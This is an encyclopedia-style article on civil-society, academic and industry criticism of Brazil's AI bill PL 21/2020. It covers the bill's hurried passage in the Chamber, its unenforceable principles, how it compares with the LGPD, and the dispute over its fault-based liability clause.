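# Civil society and academic criticism of Brazil's AI bill PL 21/2020

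## The bill, its fast passage and the objection to the procedure

PL 21/2020 (*projeto de lei*, or "bill") was a Brazilian bill on artificial intelligence. Deputy Eduardo Bismarck introduced it in February 2020 in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of the National Congress, and the Chamber passed it on 29 September 2021. The bill also needed the Senate's approval, which it never received. The Senate instead asked a committee of legal experts for a new draft, and in December 2024 it passed a different bill, PL 2338/2023. By then, digital-rights groups, research institutes and legal scholars had spent more than three years objecting to PL 21/2020. They argued that the Chamber had rushed it, that its principles created no enforceable duties, that its liability rule would leave injured people without compensation, and that it had no risk categories, bans or supervisory authority.

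The number 21/2020 refers to two different texts, and a criticism of one may not apply to the other. The *original text* is the bill as Bismarck introduced it. The *approved text*, also cited as PL 21-A/2020, is the ten-article substitute by Deputy Luísa Canziani, the bill's rapporteur (the deputy who reports on a bill to the house and may rewrite it).

### What the two texts contained

Article 1 of the approved text, which the Câmara dos Deputados dated 30 September 2021, sets the bill's scope, and article 2 defines AI systems, excluding automation that runs only on preset parameters. Article 3 lists aims such as economic development, competitiveness and better public services. Article 4 lists fifteen foundations, from free enterprise and human rights to self-regulation through codes of conduct. Article 5 sets out eight principles: beneficial purpose, human centrality, non-discrimination,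 a "search for neutrality", transparency, safety, responsible innovation, and the availability of copyrighted data for training. Under article 6, public authorities are to regulate AI only where absolutely necessary, sector by sector, in proportion to concrete risks, and after public consultation and impact analysis. Their rules are to use fault-based liability by default, under which an injured person receives compensation only if the defendant acted with intent or negligence. Article 7 covers the promotion of AI through research investment, training and regulatory sandboxes. Article 8 makes sectoral bodies responsible for applying articles 6 and 7, article 9 reserves AI legislation to the federal level, and article 10 delays the law's entry into force by 90 days.

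The original text was longer and went further into rights and duties. Salomão, Leme and colleagues counted sixteen articles in *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial*, a technical note from a research centre on the judiciary at the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV). Articles 7 and 8 covered the rights of affected people and how to defend those rights, article 9 listed duties of those who develop or operate AI, and article 13 let federal, state and municipal governments ask for an impact report. None of these articles survived as such. The approved text keeps a right to information inside its transparency principle and allows authorities to request information on safety measures where they find high risk. It drops the impact report, which the law firm TozziniFreire's *House of Representatives approves the Brazilian “Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence”* (2021) described as a set of documents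 covering a system's life cycle, with the safeguards and risk-mitigation measures for each phase.

The bill's stated values also changed. Articles 3 to 5 of the original text, reproduced in a technical note by Data Privacy Brasil (2021), a research and teaching organisation on data protection, listed respect for labour rights among the foundations and the reduction of social and regional inequalities among the aims. The approved text contains neither phrase, and it adds the encouragement of self-regulation and the freedom of business models. But Canziani's version also added protection against abusive market practices and a clause on harmony with the General Data Protection Law (LGPD) and the Consumer Protection Code. Some of the bill's harshest critics later asked the Senate to keep these two additions.

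### Who the critics were

The broadest group of critics was the Rights in the Network Coalition (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, CDR), an alliance of digital-rights groups that had 51 member organisations when it wrote to the Senate in June 2022 (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, 2022). The members listed in its submission include the research association of Data Privacy Brasil; ITS Rio, the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro; IRIS, the Institute of Reference in Internet and Society; LAPIN, the Laboratory of Public Policy and Internet; and IP.rec, a law and technology research institute in Recife. These five are most of the organisations that criticised the bill under their own names.

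Their statements are therefore not independent. LAPIN's director, Cynthia Picolo, sent the CDR submission to the Senate, and she and André Fernandes of IP.rec signed it as the contacts for the coalition's working group on AI. An objection that appears in both a CDR paper and a LAPIN paper therefore counts roughly as one objection. Coalition members did not all take the same position, though. ITS Rio filed its own contribution with two foreign research centres, which was noticeably milder and even recommended that the Senate build on the approved text's provisions on sandboxes.

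FGV is not on the CDR's list. The judge Luis Felipe Salomão coordinated the FGV note, and its contributors included judges, law professors and computer scientists. Where the FGV researchers and the coalition agree, their agreement carries more weight than another signature from within the CDR would.

### From introduction to vote

Bismarck's bill entered the Chamber on 4 February 2020. Its pace changed on 6 July 2021, when the Chamber considered a request for the urgency procedure, a rule that lets a bill go to the floor without finishing its passage through committees. The Câmara dos Deputados' *Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária (Virtual) de 06/07/2021* (2021) lists the party speakers on the request. One of them, Talíria Petrone of the left-wing party PSOL, also asked the Chamber's presidency to publish its agendas with proper notice. The request passed. (The timeline in Digital Policy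 Alert's *Bill 21/2020 approved by House of Representatives* records an approval of the bill itself on that date, which confuses the urgency vote with the later one.)

Two days later, on 8 July, the Chamber held a public hearing. The software industry association ABES, which had a speaker there, published an account of it. Rafael Sebben of Fenainfo, a federation of IT companies, opposed any regulation and said that the LGPD and the Consumer Protection Code already covered many of the issues. Fábio Cozman, who directed the AI centre at the University of São Paulo, warned against excessive constraints on Brazilian research and noted that the European Union expected to discuss its own proposal for another two or three years. Gustavo Rodrigues of IRIS wanted more legislation, with real rights and obligations, and a much wider debate beforehand. Canziani promised such a debate despite the urgency,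 saying the text would go through "a lot of dialogue" before it was ready for a vote.

Canziani presented the substitute at the end of September. The only document that gives the exact date is ABES's *Manifesto Multissetorial em Defesa do Marco Legal para a Inteligência Artificial* (2021), in which fifteen associations, most of them from business, defended the text she had presented "on 28 September". The Chamber's papers are consistent with that date but do not confirm it. According to the Câmara dos Deputados' *Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária (Virtual) de 29/09/2021* (2021), Canziani delivered her opinion on the bill during the session of 29 September, the day of the vote.

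That session began with debate on two motions to delay the bill, first by taking it off the agenda and then by postponing the discussion by one session. Leo de Brito of the Workers' Party (PT) argued for the postponement, saying that the text needed adjustments, but he later withdrew the PT's obstruction motions and the party voted for the bill. Canziani told the floor that the text drew on the best international experience, taking risk-based management from the European Union and its concepts from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose AI principles many governments have adopted. Congresso em Foco's *Câmara aprova auxílio social para gás de cozinha* reported her saying that failing to pass the bill that day would hold back investment. Valtenir Pereira of the centrist MDB said that Brazil could not fall behind. Petrone spoke against the bill, saying that PSOL thought there had been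 too little discussion and too few hearings. The bill passed by 413 votes to 15, with PSOL the only party opposed.

The Chamber then rejected two amendments. One, from the PT, would have required a public impact study before high-risk AI was developed, whereas the original text only allowed governments to request a report. Accounts of the other amendment differ. Congresso em Foco described it as a PT proposal for mechanisms for effective user participation, meant to prevent discrimination by AI programs, while TozziniFreire described it as a call for diversity measures in public administration. The session record identifies the amendments only by number.

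### The objection to the procedure

FGV researchers objected to the procedure in a note dated 16 August 2021, six weeks before the vote. The note concerns the bill's original text. They argued that a floor vote under urgency was incompatible with the debate across disciplines and sectors that the subject needed, because not even a minimal consensus existed yet. They compared this with the European Union, where the Commission had received 1,215 contributions before it proposed its AI Act, including 352 from companies and business associations, 406 from citizens and 152 from academic institutions. They asked for more hearings, new public consultations and a dedicated working group.

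At the July hearing, Rodrigues had said that IRIS wanted the kind of broad, participatory process that had produced the LGPD and the Marco Civil da Internet, the 2014 law that sets out rights and duties online. This comparison is harder for the bill's supporters to answer than the European one, because Congress had already used such a process for technology laws of similar reach.

In a letter of June 2022, nine months after the vote, the CDR wrote that the bill had taken a "hurried course" through the Chamber amid basic uncertainties, beginning with the definition of AI. It praised the Senate's hearings as a late recognition that the debate had to be open, plural and interdisciplinary. Because the coalition wrote later, and to a body whose task was to replace the bill, its letter is weaker evidence of what the groups had asked for in 2021 than the IRIS testimony or the FGV note.

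Fabro Steibel, executive director of ITS Rio, called AI regulation in Brazil *afobada* (rushed or flustered) in the title of an article. ITS Rio's *Contribuição para tomada de subsídios* (2022) summarised the article as mostly about the drafting of the bills then in Congress. The article criticised their concept of AI, their category of "AI agents" and how it fitted with the LGPD, their rules on civil and criminal liability, and their consequences for the debate on data protection and public security. On this reading, haste explains the defects in the wording. The approved text had dropped the original text's term "AI agents", so part of the criticism appears to concern a version that the Chamber did not pass.

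The German political foundation Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung published *Promoting irresponsible AI*, a commentary on the text the Chamber had approved, while the bill awaited a vote in the Senate. The commentary, written in a personal capacity, argues that the Chamber's debate ignored what experts and civil society had said about the risks to fundamental rights, while deputies gave fervent speeches on efficiency and innovation.

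The charge that critics were "ignored" describes the result better than the process. IRIS and the University of São Paulo spoke at the July hearing, and Bruno Bioni, the founder of Data Privacy Brasil, spoke at a hearing of the Chamber's science and technology committee. After the vote, Bismarck publicly thanked the federal judge Caroline Tauk, a contributor to the FGV note. The FGV researchers had asked for penalties, a fuller account of the impact report and a working group, but the text approved six weeks after their note has no penalties and no impact report.

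### How long the final text was public

ABES and its co-signatories, who supported the bill, replied that the debate had been maturing for years, that it had advanced notably in the first half of 2021, and that public hearings in both houses had contributed. They added that a principles-based law, which states aims and values and leaves specific duties and penalties to later rules or self-regulation, does not need every question settled first, and that the detailed debate would still follow, sector by sector. The bill also spent more than nineteen months in the Chamber, which gives their argument some support.

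The bill spent seventeen months on the ordinary track, but the final vote came only 85 days after the urgency vote. Salomão and colleagues conceded that Bismarck had good reason to be brief on accountability in February 2020, when no other country had a detailed legal proposal to learn from. By August 2021 the European draft existed, and they thought Congress should take the time to use it.

The more serious problem for the supporters is that the nineteen months apply only to the original text. If the date in the ABES manifesto is right, the substitute was public for about one day before the vote. The deputies voted on a "subemenda substitutiva global", a complete new text that a rapporteur offers in answer to amendments, so the final wording was probably only hours old. Earlier drafts may well have circulated. Fifteen associations agreed on a joint defence of the substitute before the end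 of September, which suggests that some of them expected it. TozziniFreire's summary of the bill, dated 7 October, included "independently of human action" in the definition of AI systems. The approved text does not contain those words, which may come from an earlier draft.

Regardless of who had seen a draft of the later text, the critics' written comments from before the vote, the FGV note and the Data Privacy Brasil note, analyse only the original text. They therefore could not address the general rule of fault-based liability in article 6, VI, which became the most contested provision of the approved text. The procedural objection is hard to answer on this point, whether or not the Chamber held enough hearings.

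Article 6, IV of the approved text itself requires public consultation, preferably online and widely publicized in advance, before the adoption of rules that affect the development and operation of AI. The clause is a guideline for authorities that would regulate AI under the new law, and it did not bind the Chamber when it considered the bill. Still, a day was too short to hold a consultation of that kind on the substitute.

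### What the Senate did with the bill

The Chamber's president, Arthur Lira, sent the bill to the Senate on 30 September 2021, with the letter that accompanies the Federal Senate's *Bill of Law No. 21, of 2020*. The Senate formally read the bill on 3 February 2022. The Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, then created a Commission of Jurists to draft a substitute for PL 21/2020 and two Senate bills, PL 5.051/2019 and PL 872/2021, according to the Federal Senate's *Relatório Final*. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission.

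The Commission did much of what the FGV researchers had wanted from the Chamber. It held public hearings, where Steibel spoke on 28 April 2022, and took written contributions, including one from ITS Rio on 10 June and one from the CDR on 30 June. According to the Senado Federal's summary of the contributions, academics generally found the bill's definition of AI too narrow. In a joint submission, an AI ethics society and the Catholic university PUCRS called it "excessively restrictive". The Commission's draft became PL 2338/2023.

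From August 2023 the Senate considered PL 21/2020 together with the new bill. The Senado Federal's official record, *Projeto de Lei n° 21, de 2020*, shows a temporary committee on AI with Senator Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur. At hearings in 2024 the committee heard from Google, the banking federation Febraban and the singer Marisa Monte. It postponed its vote in July and approved a text on 5 December 2024, after Gomes had revised the report several times, the last time on the same day.

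Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) reported that the Senate bill had drawn almost 200 amendments and went to the floor under urgency, where senators passed it on 10 December. Both bills therefore advanced under urgency, but in the Senate it came after the committee had finished its work. Five days passed between the committee's text and the floor vote, although Gomes filed a further report on the last day.

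The same vote ended PL 21/2020. The Senate declared it *prejudicada* (moot, because another bill on the subject had passed) and archived it with six other AI bills. Digital Policy Alert labels it "rejected", which is not quite accurate because senators never voted on its merits. PL 2338/2023 went to the Chamber of Deputies, where Canziani, the rapporteur of PL 21/2020, has chaired the special committee examining the new bill.

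## Principles without enforceable duties, and the effect on existing rights

The approved text contains few specific duties because its supporters wanted few. In their manifesto of September 2021, ABES and fourteen other associations argued for starting with a law of principles and adding detailed rules later, sector by sector. They stressed that AI has a broad range of uses, including oil prospecting and raising crops and livestock, which often involve no personal data, so a debate centred on privacy could hold back uses that raise no privacy problem. They also opposed bans in advance.

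The associations held that Brazil's constitution, laws and institutions already protected individual rights. They argued that AI therefore needed neither a new authority nor its own penalties, and that public money was short. TozziniFreire Advogados (2022) gave examples in a letter to the Senate's Commission of Jurists, arguing that consumer protection bodies can act under the Consumer Protection Code if a company uses AI on consumers. The central bank, the securities commission and the telecoms regulator can likewise act in their own fields, where they already deal with AI.

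The law firm also argued that no developer can guarantee an algorithm that is unbiased, secure and accurate in every circumstance, a point the critics rarely answered. It said a law requiring this would discourage people from developing AI at all, so it wanted correcting bias to remain an aim. But it also proposed adding human dignity and the free development of personality to the bill's aims, and it favoured some form of precautionary principle, for example through risk assessments before use.

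The supporters' case has two weak points. If AI reaches far beyond data protection, the LGPD cannot fill the gap in those other areas. For example, when a bank scores a small company, the LGPD gives the company no right to an explanation, because it protects only natural persons. Other laws may help, but the associations did not say which.

The promise of later rules is also doubtful, because regulators would have started from a presumption against new duties. Under article 8 of the approved text, sectoral bodies were to "establish rights, duties, and responsibilities", but article 6 allowed them to regulate AI specifically only when "absolutely necessary" to secure compliance with existing law. They would also have had to weigh a system's risks against its social and economic benefits, and against the risks of similar systems that do not use AI. Under article 4, codes of conduct could serve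 as evidence of compliance.

### What the critics found missing

Data Privacy Brasil objected in 2021 that the original text of PL 21/2020, though meant to be legislation, relied so heavily on principles that it had the same central weakness as soft law, meaning non-binding ethical frameworks, technical standards and codes of conduct. Governments had mostly approached AI through soft law, though some were now turning to legislation. In the organisation's view, the weakness of soft law was that the state could neither compel nor supervise anyone on the basis of such general principles.

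Data Privacy Brasil wanted to keep the principles but combine them with command and control, in which the state lists what is allowed and forbidden and punishes breaches. It accepted that strict command and control had also proved insufficient by itself. It thought principles could guide developers and give civil society something to invoke until institutions were mature enough for more specific duties, a role that ABES could have accepted. Their disagreement was therefore fairly narrow. ABES thought a first law could do without duties of its own, while Data Privacy Brasil thought it needed at least some.

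In *Nota Técnica sobre o Projeto de Lei 21/2020*, the FGV note of August 2021, Salomão, Leme and colleagues instead considered the same original text binding. Article 9 imposed duties on those who develop or operate AI, and the accountability principle in article 6 required them to show that they complied. The FGV researchers distinguished coercion from punishment, arguing that a rule can be compulsory even if the law sets no penalty for breaking it. They criticised the text for not allocating responsibilities clearly and for having no penalties. For comparison, they cited article 71 of the European Commission's 2021 proposal, which set fines of up to 30 million euros or 6% of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches.

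This disagreement matters more for the approved text than for the original. The Chamber dropped the articles on duties and rights, which had given the FGV researchers most of their grounds for calling the bill binding, and it added no penalties. Data Privacy Brasil's description was debatable when it was written, but it fits the approved text rather well.

The approved text contains some obligations. Under its principle of "responsible innovation", developers and operators should document their internal management and take responsibility for results, within the limits of their participation. The principle of "security and prevention" covers risk management over a system's whole life, taking into account what is reasonable, available and economically feasible. Neither principle sets out what the documents must contain, who may inspect them or what happens if a company keeps none.

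In June 2022, Coalizão Direitos na Rede warned the Senate that the approved text offered an insufficient set of principles "without effective mechanisms" for putting them into practice. It added that supervision presupposes obligations and sanctions, so any body that Congress asked to supervise this law would have nothing to check. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that existing agencies would enforce the bill, because PL 21/2020 would have given them little to enforce beyond their own laws.

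### Whether the bill would have weakened the LGPD

Some critics also argued that the approved text would reduce rights Brazilians already had. According to the commentary published by Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, the bill's principles on discrimination, neutrality and transparency are narrower than the matching principles in the LGPD.

The bill's wording on discrimination supports the commentary. The LGPD prohibits processing personal data for unlawful or abusive discriminatory purposes. Article 5, III of the approved text provides only for "mitigation of the possibility" that people will use AI for such purposes. Article 5, IV, the "search for neutrality", merely recommends that developers and operators identify and reduce biases that conflict with existing law. TozziniFreire's argument that perfection is impossible does not justify the weaker wording, because the LGPD bans a purpose, which any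 company can avoid, and does not require a flawless algorithm. However, the bill's non-discrimination principle also covers systems that use no personal data.

The commentary is less reliable on transparency. It describes the bill's principle as applying only where there is a high risk to fundamental rights. In the English version of the approved text from the Federal Senate, article 5, V gives people a right to know that they are communicating directly with an AI system and who operates it, regardless of risk. Only the right to know the general criteria by which the system works depends on a potential "relevant risk" to fundamental rights.

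The commentary also cites the wrong article of the LGPD, though the error does not affect the substance of its point. It attributes the right to information about automated decisions to article 21, paragraph 1. Article 21 has no paragraphs, and it bars data about a person's exercise of their rights from being used against them. The right to information is in article 20, paragraph 1, and the right to a review is in that article's opening sentence.

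### A refused loan

Article 20 of the LGPD covers decisions made entirely by automated systems, including those that define a person's credit profile. Someone refused a loan by a bank's scoring system can therefore ask for a review and for clear information on the criteria and procedures behind the decision. The bank may withhold trade secrets, but the data protection authority may then audit the system for discrimination. The review need not involve a human being. Congress upheld a veto of the clause that required human involvement, according to TozziniFreire Advogados, which wanted the AI law to keep that position.

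The table compares what the applicant could demand under each law taken alone.

| Demand | LGPD | Approved text of PL 21/2020 |
|---|---|---|
| To know that an automated system was involved | Yes, as part of the information on how the bank processes personal data | Only if the applicant communicated directly with the system, for example through a chatbot |
| To know who is responsible | Yes | Yes, the entity that operates the system |
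| To know the criteria | Criteria and procedures used for the decision, except trade secrets | General criteria of the system, except trade secrets, and only where there is a potential relevant risk to fundamental rights |
| To have the decision reviewed | Yes, though not necessarily by a person | No provision |
| Protection from discrimination | A ban on processing data for discriminatory purposes | Mitigation of possible discriminatory use, and a recommendation to look for bias |
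| Penalties for a breach | Yes, including fines | None of its own |

The LGPD gives this applicant more on almost every point. The approved text would have added something if a bank employee made the final decision after seeing the score, because Article 20 of the LGPD covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, whereas the bill's right to know the general criteria has no such limit. However, the bill does not define "relevant risk" or say who decides whether a scoring system poses one.

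TozziniFreire wanted to delete the rights to know a system's operator and its general criteria. It preferred a principle without specific duties and thought that naming the operator might conflict with privacy. The privacy concern makes sense for an individual who runs a system alone, but hardly for a bank. Without these two rights, an applicant who had not dealt with a chatbot would have gained nothing from the bill's transparency principle. Such applications are close to the interests of some of the bill's supporters, including the national association of credit bureaus, which signed the ABES manifesto.

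The applicant could still have relied on article 20 of the LGPD if the bill had become law. Article 4, XV of the approved text makes harmony with the LGPD one of the foundations of AI in Brazil, and no article repeals any part of the LGPD. Under Brazil's general statute on how laws apply, a new law that merely adds provisions alongside existing ones does not revoke them. The commentary's claim that the bill "restricts" the LGPD is therefore too strong.

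A milder version of the charge is more plausible. A lender accused of discrimination could have argued that Congress had considered AI specifically and had chosen mitigation over prohibition. Article 4, XV would have helped the applicant respond, but its general call for harmony does not settle which wording should prevail when two laws differ. The coalition raised a similar worry about the bill's liability rule, warning that badly drafted special rules can weaken general ones. Because the bill never became law, it is impossible to know how far judges would have accepted the lender's argument.

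### How academics judged the text

Academic work on the approved text mostly supports the critics, but some of it comes from people close to them.

The most systematic assessment is Oliveira Neto's *Paradigma jurídico-político-econômico-administrativo do Estado moderno* (2023), a master's dissertation in law at the University of Brasília. It uses the theory of responsive regulation, in which the state adapts its response to the conduct of those it regulates, typically starting with persuasion and moving to penalties if that fails. Oliveira Neto scored five instruments on two sets of indicators, one for fit with the dissertation's model of a democratic and participatory regulatory state and the other for fit with theories of responsive regulation. The instruments were the OECD's recommendation on AI, PL 21/2020 as the Chamber passed it, a resolution on AI in the courts, the government's AI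 strategy and PL 2338/2023.

PL 21/2020 scored low on the first set because it relied too much on self-regulation, and middling on the second. PL 2338/2023 was "exemplary" on both and was the only instrument with a satisfactory overall result. The courts' resolution also scored low on the first set, but because it relied mainly on command and control. The index therefore does not simply reward strictness, which makes the low score for PL 21/2020 more informative. However, Oliveira Neto both devised and applied the indicators, and they measure the design of a text, not its effects.

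Silva, Pita and Costa (2022) surveyed the bills in Congress that mentioned AI up to the end of 2021. Their chapter, *Perspectivas e tendências regulatórias da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, appeared in a collection from LaPCom, the University of Brasília's communications policy laboratory. They counted 28 bills, although their list includes PL 21/2020 twice, once for each house. PL 21/2020 was the only one that had passed either house. They considered its principles reasonable, but found that for enforcement it mainly referred to self-regulation and public administration, with no clearly responsible body. They feared that the law would have no practical effect while giving the public the false impression that the state had regulated AI.

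Silva and colleagues also give a political explanation for the bill's thinness. Advisers to the Frente Digital, a parliamentary group on the digital economy that Canziani came to chair, told them that the Chamber had hurried to overtake PL 872/2021, a more restrictive Senate bill. The house that passes a bill first has the final say on the other house's changes. If the Chamber mainly wanted to secure that final say, the bill's content mattered less. This explanation relies on unnamed advisers, but it is consistent with the speed of the vote.

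*Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Brazil*, a 2024 essay by Figueira, Garrote and Zanatta, describes two camps. One wanted minimal state intervention and trusted companies to write their own codes of conduct. The other, made up of scholars, lawyers and civil society groups, wanted a law based on fundamental rights, with strong duties that apply before a system comes into use. The essay draws on Brazilian writers on racism and colonial history to examine whose interests the bill's principles served. It argues that "humanity" and "human centrality" are too vague to have any effect, and notes that the text never directly prohibits discriminatory AI systems. It argues that the original text also failed to protect minorities.

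Several participants do not fit neatly into either camp. Data Privacy Brasil defended principles as part of a mix, and TozziniFreire asked for more human-rights language. Businesses were not alone in worrying that detailed rules on technology soon become obsolete. Figueira and colleagues quote an earlier article on Brazil's internet law in which Fabro Steibel of ITS Rio and two co-authors recommended a principles-based approach for that reason, while adding that the state must still act to protect fundamental rights.

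The chapter and the essay both have ties to the campaign against the bill. LaPCom and Intervozes, the group Marina Pita is associated with, belong to the Coalizão Direitos na Rede. Rafael Zanatta directs Data Privacy Brasil's research association. Despite the limits of its index, the dissertation is better evidence of how the bill's text looked to someone outside these groups.

### What the critics wanted to keep

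The coalition asked the Senate for a general revision of the approved text but wanted to keep several clauses. It called article 4, XIV and XV, on fair competition and harmony with existing laws, extremely welcome. It argued that a dominant company can use AI to entrench its position, for example by influencing consumers with tools that small competitors cannot get. It also argued that AI makes it easier for companies to coordinate prices across a sector, because it can assess and adjust offers quickly, and that companies might blame an algorithm for anti-competitive conduct and deny any knowledge of it. The coalition therefore wanted more detailed competition rules in addition to the two clauses.

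The coalition also supported article 5, VIII, under which training an AI system on protected data and texts does not infringe copyright, as long as it does not affect the owner's normal exploitation of the work. It gave the example of the immunologist Helder Nakaya, who used photographs of a parasite to train a system that can recognise it through an ordinary microscope. Having to find and pay the owner of every photograph might have made such research impossible. The coalition asked the Senate to add "other intellectual works" to the clause, so that it would clearly cover images, and to keep the exception at least for research, development and innovation.

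This was an unusual position for critics who accused the bill of favouring business, because the exception would have helped large AI companies as well as university laboratories. Silva and colleagues also praised the exception, and disclosed that Pita had worked to have it included. TozziniFreire, which supported the bill, wrote that the text did not deal with the subject, apparently overlooking the clause.

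ITS Rio wanted to build on regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test new products under a regulator's supervision, often with relaxed rules. Article 7, VII encourages them alongside sectoral self-regulation. TozziniFreire also thought regulators could set up sandboxes for AI, and pointed out that the central bank and the insurance and securities regulators had already set them up in other areas.

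### The rights in PL 2338/2023

The successor bill has a chapter on the rights of affected people, which the approved text of PL 21/2020 lacked. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA*, a 2025 briefing for the Chamber committee, reproduces its articles 5 to 11. Anyone affected by an AI system would have the right to know that they are interacting with one, to have their data protected under the LGPD and to have unlawful direct or indirect bias corrected. People affected by a high-risk system could also demand an explanation, contest the result and obtain human review, "taking into account the context, the risk and the state of the art". The explanation would have to be free, in plain language and given within a reasonable time.

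A refused loan applicant would gain most from human review, which Congress had left out of the LGPD, but only if the law classed the bank's scoring system as high-risk.

The coalition called the chapter non-negotiable but still asked for changes. It wanted everyone affected by a system, at any level of risk, to have a right to human participation and review, and to information on what the system can and cannot do. It wanted the rights to explanation and review to apply to lower-risk systems where someone can show danger or actual harm. It also wanted users to be able to refuse the use of their information for training. This is compatible with the coalition's support for the copyright exception in 2022, when it already stressed that the LGPD applies to personal data.

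The coalition disagreed most sharply with the bill on human oversight. Article 8 of PL 2338/2023 waives oversight of a high-risk system where it is demonstrably impossible or would take disproportionate effort, as long as the company adopts effective alternatives. The coalition would keep such a system off the market. This would close an obvious loophole, but it would also exclude a system whose alternative safeguards worked well. TozziniFreire's warning about impossible obligations is more convincing here than it was against the LGPD's ban on discriminatory purposes.

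The coalition proposed no change to article 11, which would let people defend these rights, individually or collectively, before the competent administrative body or in court.

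## Fault-based liability for harm caused by AI

Article 6, VI is the most contested clause of the approved text. In the Federal Senate's English version, it states that liability rules for those who develop or operate AI systems "shall be based on subjective liability" unless another law provides otherwise. "Subjective" is the Brazilian legal term for fault-based. The rules must also consider each party's "effective participation", the specific damage, and how the parties can show compliance through reasonable efforts that match international standards and best market practice. The criticism of this clause concerns only the approved text.

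Under fault-based liability, an injured person has to prove the damage, the defendant's act, the causal link between them, and the defendant's intent or negligence. Strict liability removes the last requirement. If a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian, she has to show under either rule that the robot caused her injury. Under a fault-based rule, she also has to show that the company was at fault, perhaps because it skipped a test or ignored earlier accidents, and the company holds the records that could prove it.

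Brazilian law already uses both fault-based and strict liability. Article 927 of the Civil Code generally bases liability on unlawful conduct, but its sole paragraph requires compensation regardless of fault in cases specified by statute, or where the defendant's normal activity by its nature creates a risk to other people's rights. Articles 12 to 14 of the Consumer Protection Code make manufacturers, importers and service providers strictly liable for defects, and sellers too in some cases, such as when nobody can identify the manufacturer. Consumers do not have to prove negligence, but the product or service must have been defective, meaning less safe than people could reasonably expect.

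### Schreiber's letter

Anderson Schreiber, a professor of civil law at the State University of Rio de Janeiro, asked the Commission of Jurists to drop the clause. He gave four reasons in a letter of 10 June 2022, *Responsabilidade civil por danos causados pela Inteligência Artificial*.

He wrote that the clause creates no liability regime and only states a preference that a later law would have to put into effect. He called this an unusual "recommendation" from today's legislators to future ones, who could ignore it. This slightly underrates the clause, because article 8 lets sectoral bodies establish responsibilities in line with article 6. A regulator could therefore have acted on the preference without waiting for Congress, although it could not have overridden the Civil Code.

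Schreiber then argued that if Brazilian law favors any liability regime for AI, it is strict liability. He relied on the Civil Code's rule for risky activities (article 927, sole paragraph) and on the Consumer Protection Code, and said that a preference for fault would open a "fracture" in the legal system. Article 6, VI was only a recommendation, so any such effect would most likely have come through the courts. A judge applying the Civil Code rule has to decide whether an activity is risky by nature, and an AI company could have cited article 6, VI as a sign that Congress thought fault should normally decide liability. The claimant could have answered that the Civil Code rule is itself a law that "provides otherwise", and the approved text does not settle which of them would be right.

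Schreiber's third reason was that the bill is inconsistent, because it treats AI as a source of risk throughout but departs from the liability rule that Brazilian law attaches to risk. Article 6 makes regulation depend on each system's risks, and article 8 requires authorities to monitor how companies manage risk. This argument is the weakest of the four, because a regulator can assess risks case by case and find that many are small.

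Finally, Schreiber argued that no single liability regime suits all uses of AI. He compared the clause to having one liability rule for all uses of medicine. Brazilian law instead distinguishes between companies that provide medical services and individual doctors, and between a duty to take proper care and a duty to achieve a result. His argument applies equally to a general rule of strict liability, which he did not ask for.

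### The liability panel of 13 May 2022

Schreiber had made the same argument a month earlier at a public hearing of the Commission. All four speakers on the liability panel rejected the clause, according to the Senado Federal's *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022).

Caitlin Mulholland, a law professor at the Catholic university PUC-Rio, said that fault-based liability would place too heavy a burden on victims, who would have to identify negligence in a system that may be opaque. She preferred strict liability, based on the risk rule in article 927 of the Civil Code, and supported compulsory insurance. But she did not want the bill to regulate liability at all, because the Consumer Protection Code, the Constitution and the Civil Code already supplied mature solutions. She also said, however, that courts had applied the risk rule very little, although scholars had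 developed it extensively, so a victim outside consumer and public law could not count on it.

Nelson Rosenvald, of the Brazilian Institute for the Study of Civil Liability, objected to the term "subjective liability". Some lawyers understand it as personal blame, others as the breach of a duty, and it could also include presumed fault, where the defendant has to prove that it took care. He also pointed to other forms of strict liability in the Civil Code. Employers, for example, are liable for harm caused by their employees, and he thought a hospital could be liable for harm caused by a surgical robot in much the same way.

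Rosenvald was less confident than Mulholland that existing law covers everything. A supplier could argue that its machine worked perfectly and that the harm came from the machine's autonomy. The product would then have no defect, and the Consumer Protection Code may not help. He proposed imposing duties on developers, such as building in an emergency shutdown and updating the software for as long as it is on the market, and treating any breach as a defect. He was also open to a list of high-risk activities that the authorities could revise as technology changes.

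The fourth speaker, Gisela Sampaio of the law firm BMA Advogados, compared a fully self-driving car with an app that recommends medical treatments. She said that if she had to choose one rule for the makers of both, she would choose strict liability. Liability would differ more between the users of the two products. Brazilian courts already hold car owners strictly liable for accidents that other drivers negligently cause with their cars. The Consumer Protection Code exempts independent professionals from strict liability, so a doctor who follows the app's advice would be liable only if at fault.

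The panel's unanimity deserves somewhat less weight because the Commission had invited the speakers, and one of the two moderators, Filipe Medon, had written a book on AI and liability under Schreiber's supervision. Medon opened the session by saying that full compensation for victims had to be the guiding aim. However, Sampaio, who mentioned that she acts for insurance companies, was as firm as the others. She said that twenty specialists in civil liability would have given the same answer as four.

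The speakers also saw limits to strict liability. Clara Iglesias Keller, a member of the Commission, asked how anyone could prove harm from opaque systems under either regime. Mulholland called her reply a "non-answer" and said that the hardest part would be to prove that the AI system had caused the damage, which victims must do even under strict liability. Sampaio agreed and added that human decisions and AI output will often contribute to the same harm.

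### The burden of proof and the algorithm as an excuse

Coalizão Direitos na Rede told the Commission that a fault-based rule would let AI developers cause damage without properly answering for it. It saw no technical reason to treat an AI system sold as a product differently from any other product. It also objected that consumers would have to prove the damage they had suffered, but this description of the burden of proof was imprecise, because claimants must prove damage under strict liability too. The coalition acknowledged that the Consumer Protection Code would continue to govern consumer cases.

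According to the commentary published by Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, an injured person would have to find the mistake, trace it to a particular participant in the system's life cycle, and show that this participant was at fault. Because AI systems can act autonomously and unpredictably, it is hard to separate harm caused by human error from harm caused by the algorithm's normal operation. The commentary argued that victims should be compensated for both.

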